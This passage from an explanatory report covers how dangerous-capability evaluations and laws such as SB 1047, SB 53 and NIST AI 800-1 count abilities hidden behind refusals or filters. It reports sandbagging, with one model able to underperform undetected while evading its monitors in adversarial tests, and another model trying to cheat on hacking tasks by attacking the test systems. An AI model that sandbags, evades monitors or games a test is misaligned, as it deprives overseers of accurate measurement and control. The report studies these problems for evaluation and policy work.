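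OpenAI could fix this by giving skilled testers ordinary accounts and asking them to exploit the same 20 browser flaws. Suppose the model exploits 15 of them without safeguards, and the testers exploit one in a month with safeguards on. Readers would then know roughly how much the safeguards limit skilled users with ordinary accounts. A company that thinks detailed scores are too sensitive to publish could still follow FAR.AI's minimum recommendation and disclose whether the model exceeds a danger threshold chosen in advance. OpenAI did at least this much for Astra.

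### Helpful-only models as stand-ins

To find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse, testers often use a helpful-only version. They can use the same version to test biology, hacking and anything else. But its weights differ from the released model's, so its score is only an estimate of the released model's hidden ability.

The estimate can be too low if the released model improved after the company made the helpful-only version. It can be too high if training the helpful-only version to comply with dangerous requests also taught it something about the subject. The company can check this by giving both versions harmless questions from the same field, which neither should refuse. Suppose the helpful-only version scores 80% on harmless biology and 70% on dangerous biology, and the released model scores 84% on the harmless set. The released model would then probably score a little above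 70% on the dangerous set if it didn't refuse. If the threshold is 72%, the company should not treat the 70% as a pass.

A helpful-only model may also do worse than it could. Redwood Research lists some possible reasons: the model might keep some aversion to harmful tasks, imitate how a person would answer when a better method is available, or sandbag. Training a model to be helpful removes these habits only if they show up during the training. A developer can probably remove an aversion to harm by including some dangerous tasks, but the training would not change a model that underperformed only on a few crucial tests.

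Retraining the model on the dangerous task is a stronger method, but it can fail in a similar way. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for retraining and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the retraining never corrects it.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, has become a more practical concern with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, where researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. The tests don't show that it sandbags on its own initiative. Sandbagging can't have made Astra's hacking rating too low, since that rating is already Critical, the top level, but it could hide a higher level in biology or AI research. Under OpenAI's framework, testers in such cases must find a method that overcomes the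 sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit.

### The attacker's labor and skill

Even with a perfect stand-in for the released model, testers would still have to decide how hard to try to elicit its capabilities. Redwood Research says this depends on the purpose of the test. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human attacker could get from a model, while "generalization-bounding" elicitation does so for what the model might do by itself if something in ordinary use triggers dangerous behavior.

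For human attackers, the comparison is mostly about labor and skill. Suppose five expert testers spend two weeks, or 400 hours in total, trying to get a working attack from a product and fail. Their failure is good evidence that an amateur would fail in 100 hours, but poor evidence that ten equally skilled criminals would fail in six months, or around 10,000 hours. A thousand amateurs who spend ten hours each also add up to 10,000 hours, and one of them might get lucky and publish the method.

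Tying a result to a particular attacker also resolves an apparent conflict between OpenAI, which calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities, and Redwood Research, which wants an upper bound. The same test result is a lower bound on what anyone might ever get from the model, and it can be an upper bound on what a specified, weaker attacker could get this year.

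Retesting a closed model can keep the upper bound current. Attackers will read about new jailbreaks and tools, but testers can read the same publications and so keep their advantage.

Trained refusals mostly concern what users ask for, so they offer less reassurance about what a model might do by itself. OpenAI tested what Astra does by itself using very hard hacking tasks, in a simulation where the model could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but it measures a propensity under particular conditions and doesn't set an upper limit. On September 9 OpenAI revised the system card to acknowledge that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

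Companies vary widely in how well they justify their assumptions about attackers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies on whether they explain why the company's elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers can do. OpenAI got 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%. Five companies got zero because nothing in their policies suggested that testers should match attackers. A low danger score from one of these five could mean that the model is harmless or that the testers stopped at the first refusal.

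The policies are weaker still on keeping the comparison up to date. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of elicitation. Seven scored 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule, though Anthropic got full marks. The scores are based on written policies, and Stelling and colleagues caution that actual practice may be better or worse.

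## Legal definitions that count safeguarded capabilities

OpenAI could drop its second rating because it wrote the policy that required the rating, but lawmakers can change a law less easily. If a law applies only to dangerous models, lawmakers have to define whether a model that refuses dangerous requests counts as dangerous.

### "Easily modified": the 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the federal government about their safety tests and how they protected the weights. NTIA's *Glossary* reproduces the definition, whose main parts are these:

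| Part of the definition | What it counts | For which elicitor |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training data, many uses, "at least tens of billions of parameters" | The generality and size of the model | None in particular |
| The model "exhibits" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks | What it does as it stands | Anyone using it |
| It "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance | What it could do after a small change | Someone able to make the change cheaply |
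| It qualifies despite "technical safeguards" for end users | Refused and filtered behavior | Someone the safeguards don't stop |

The third part doesn't specify who would modify the model. With an open model it could be anyone, but with a closed one it would mostly be the developer or someone who stole the weights. The definition covers both cases, regardless of how well a company guards its weights.

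The order limited how much effort or money a modification could take only by the word "easily", and it gave no figure. Training away Llama 2's refusals for under $200 surely qualifies. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a less clear case, since retraining them took little computing but expensive material. The order did not distinguish between uncovering an old skill and adding a new one, so a high relearning ratio would not have excluded a model that was still easy to retrain.

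The last row refers to safeguards that "attempt" to keep users from unsafe capabilities, so even a model with a perfect filter would be covered. But this part assumes that the capabilities exist. A developer who kept the dangerous material out of training might have escaped the definition, provided nobody could easily put it back. That seems a sensible incentive, since removing knowledge, unlike adding a filter, protects against someone who steals the model.

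One of the order's examples of danger is a model that makes it much easier for "non-experts" to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The non-experts need not modify the model themselves, because an expert could retrain it and publish the result, as in METR's example of the biology start-up.

The government had little occasion to apply the definition. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of their capabilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. NIST's *dual-use foundation model*, an entry in the standards agency's online glossary, still carried the full definition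 in May 2026, including the sentence on safeguards.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The April 8 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform similarly. It defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable harms such as a mass-casualty weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause $500 million of damage.

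Such a capability counted even if it "would not manifest but for" modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". The modifications could include more training, new tools or data, and "removing safeguards". These experts are a much stronger elicitor than the one in Biden's order, because the bill did not limit their time or money. In the invented example based on gpt-oss, SB 1047 would have counted the full 40% that the model reached with a browser and specialist training.

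The bill was also narrower in that the harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Suppose a group would succeed at an attack 5% of the time with ordinary tools and 40% of the time with any one of three covered models. Each model adds nothing for a group that already has the other two, but all three would still have a hazardous capability because the comparison is with having no covered model. This avoids the problem Wallace and colleagues describe, in which every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

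At the next step, a developer whose model might have a hazardous capability could still train and release it if its safeguards were good enough to prevent critical harms. OpenAI's 2025 framework also assesses capabilities before safeguards.

Developers could avoid most of the bill's duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. They had to consider this before training began, which meant predicting what outside experts might do with a model that did not exist yet. Developers who claimed the exemption had to certify their finding under penalty of perjury. A developer who made an honest mistake could stay in compliance by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the other requirements.

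### Later drafts and the veto

By June 5, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had changed its standard from excluding the possibility that a model had hazardous capabilities to "reasonable assurance" that it lacked them. Under the new text, this did not require full or practical certainty. The clause about expert modification stayed, but a model retrained with more than 25% of the original computing power no longer counted as a derivative of the first developer's model.

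*SB 1047*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, proposed dropping the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities and requiring outside audits from 2028. The bill's final text also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and directly addressed the risk of critical harm from a model or its derivatives. According to the law firm Pillsbury, derivatives included copies that had been fine-tuned or otherwise modified. Modified behavior therefore still counted, but no longer as part of a definition of capability.

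By then, a fixed limit had replaced the 25% rule. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explains that retraining with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would produce a new covered model. Whoever did the retraining would count as the new model's developer, according to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the old and new limits were close. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the June limit would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the later one. The change therefore helped the developers of the largest models most, because they would have been responsible for less of other people's retraining.

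The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people were using them in high-risk settings. This objection was about which models the bill covered, not how it treated refused behavior.

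### Rules and guidance since then

The rules that followed mostly deal with hidden abilities in their testing requirements, if at all:

| Rule | Safeguards | Modification | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Evaluators need a version with the fewest safeguards | Retraining is one method of elicitation | Testers must match realistic misusers |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | Models qualify despite them | "Easily modified" models qualify | Testers should allow for any gap between themselves and attackers |
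| California's SB 53 (2025) | Not in the definition of a frontier model | The developer's own retraining adds to the computing total | Not in the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Not in the definition of a frontier model | Testing had to consider whether modification could raise the risk | Not in the definition |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its rules on elicitation apply to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Testers have to match the elicitation skills of the misusers in each risk scenario, as well as the tools and setting in which people will probably use the model. What the model can do after retraining counts if the scenario involves a state that steals the weights, but much less may count if it involves an amateur with an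 ordinary account.

The Code comes closer than the other rules to treating capability as relative to whoever is trying to elicit it. But it doesn't specify how often a misuser must succeed or how much time or money they can use, so two companies could imagine different misusers and reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released the first draft of its AI 800-1 guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024. The draft required testers to assess what an attacker could achieve "given access to the weights". It also required them to state how long a red team's result was meant to hold, which was useful because attackers' methods improve.

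The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drops both of these instructions but keeps most of their substance. Under this draft, testers should get the best performance they can by changing prompts, adding software or retraining. They should then find the lowest level of access, from a limited API to the weights, at which a red team succeeds. Developers would then know which elicitors to worry about, which they couldn't learn from a single danger score. The draft also suggests testing the model with and without safeguards, and inside a finished product.

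AI 800-1 is voluntary, and NIST seems never to have finalized it. The comment period closed on March 15, 2025, and a year later NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) still listed the second draft as the latest version.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any retraining by its developer. Adding a filter doesn't exempt a model from this definition, because it doesn't reduce the computing already used. Large developers must publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage from one incident. But they set their own thresholds, and a developer could apparently comply while counting only what its product does for typical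 users, as long as it published that method and followed it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with more specific wording on testing. It required developers to examine whether someone could misuse a model, modify it or combine it with other software in a way that made critical harm more likely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it along the lines of California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to models mainly according to the computing used to train them.

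The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, took a different approach. It creates a category called "covered frontier model", and officials use a classified test of advanced hacking ability to decide which models belong in it, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) adds that the director of the National Security Agency controls the designation and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The government used export controls when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order.

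Outsiders can't tell how this test treats refusals. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10. The treatment of refusals could determine whether a model is covered. For example, if officials tested the public version of GPT-6 Astra, it might fall below the threshold because it refuses to create exploits.

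### How much of other people's work should count?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the technology group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations among the bill's opponents. Opponents often complained that the bill made developers answer for what others did with their models. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) warned that developers who licensed their models would have to ensure that nobody could retrain those models to have hazardous capabilities. No known technique can guarantee this against someone who has the weights. The warning somewhat overstates the duty, because the April and June texts required "reasonable" safeguards. But a developer that published its weights would have had few safeguards left to offer.

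Critics also worry that such definitions cover ordinary open models. The size requirement in Biden's order does little to prevent this, since Meta's Llama models with 70 billion weights already met it. The requirement of dangerous performance does offer protection, and NTIA notes that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. How much it protects ordinary models depends on what "easily" means. If it means a few hundred dollars of retraining, an open model qualifies only if it already has most of the dangerous skill. Many more models would qualify if it includes months of work by specialists.

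The software industry group SIIA complained that NIST's first draft treated dual-use models as all alike. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. NIST did put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, and on guidance proportionate to open models. It kept the sentence about safeguards, so the changes affected its recommendations to developers more than which models it covers.

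The main argument for a broad definition is that companies could easily evade a narrow one. If a law counted only the capabilities users can access, a company could exempt a dangerous model by adding a filter, then weaken the filter after release. The law might also apply to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, although a thief would get the same weights from either. The problem is worse for open models because, as NTIA warns, people can remove "superficial safeguards" from them.

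This argument is convincing for filters and trained refusals, which hide skills that the developer's training produced. It is weaker for skills that somebody else adds with specialist data and a large budget. SB 1047's limits on retraining were an attempt to divide the responsibility. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider once it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

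However, computing power is a poor measure of who contributed what. Under SB 1047's final text, the original developer of a covered model would still have had duties concerning a version that somebody else had spent $9 million retraining. That is more than twice the illustrative cost of training gpt-oss-120b. The limit would not have counted money spent on data and experts.

A regulator could instead ask for the same retraining on both the new model and the best one already available. Suppose the new model succeeds at a dangerous task 40% of the time and the older one 35%. Most of the danger existed before the release, so it would be unfair to hold the new model's developer responsible for all of it. But the regulator would also need a limit on the total, because small increases add up over successive releases.
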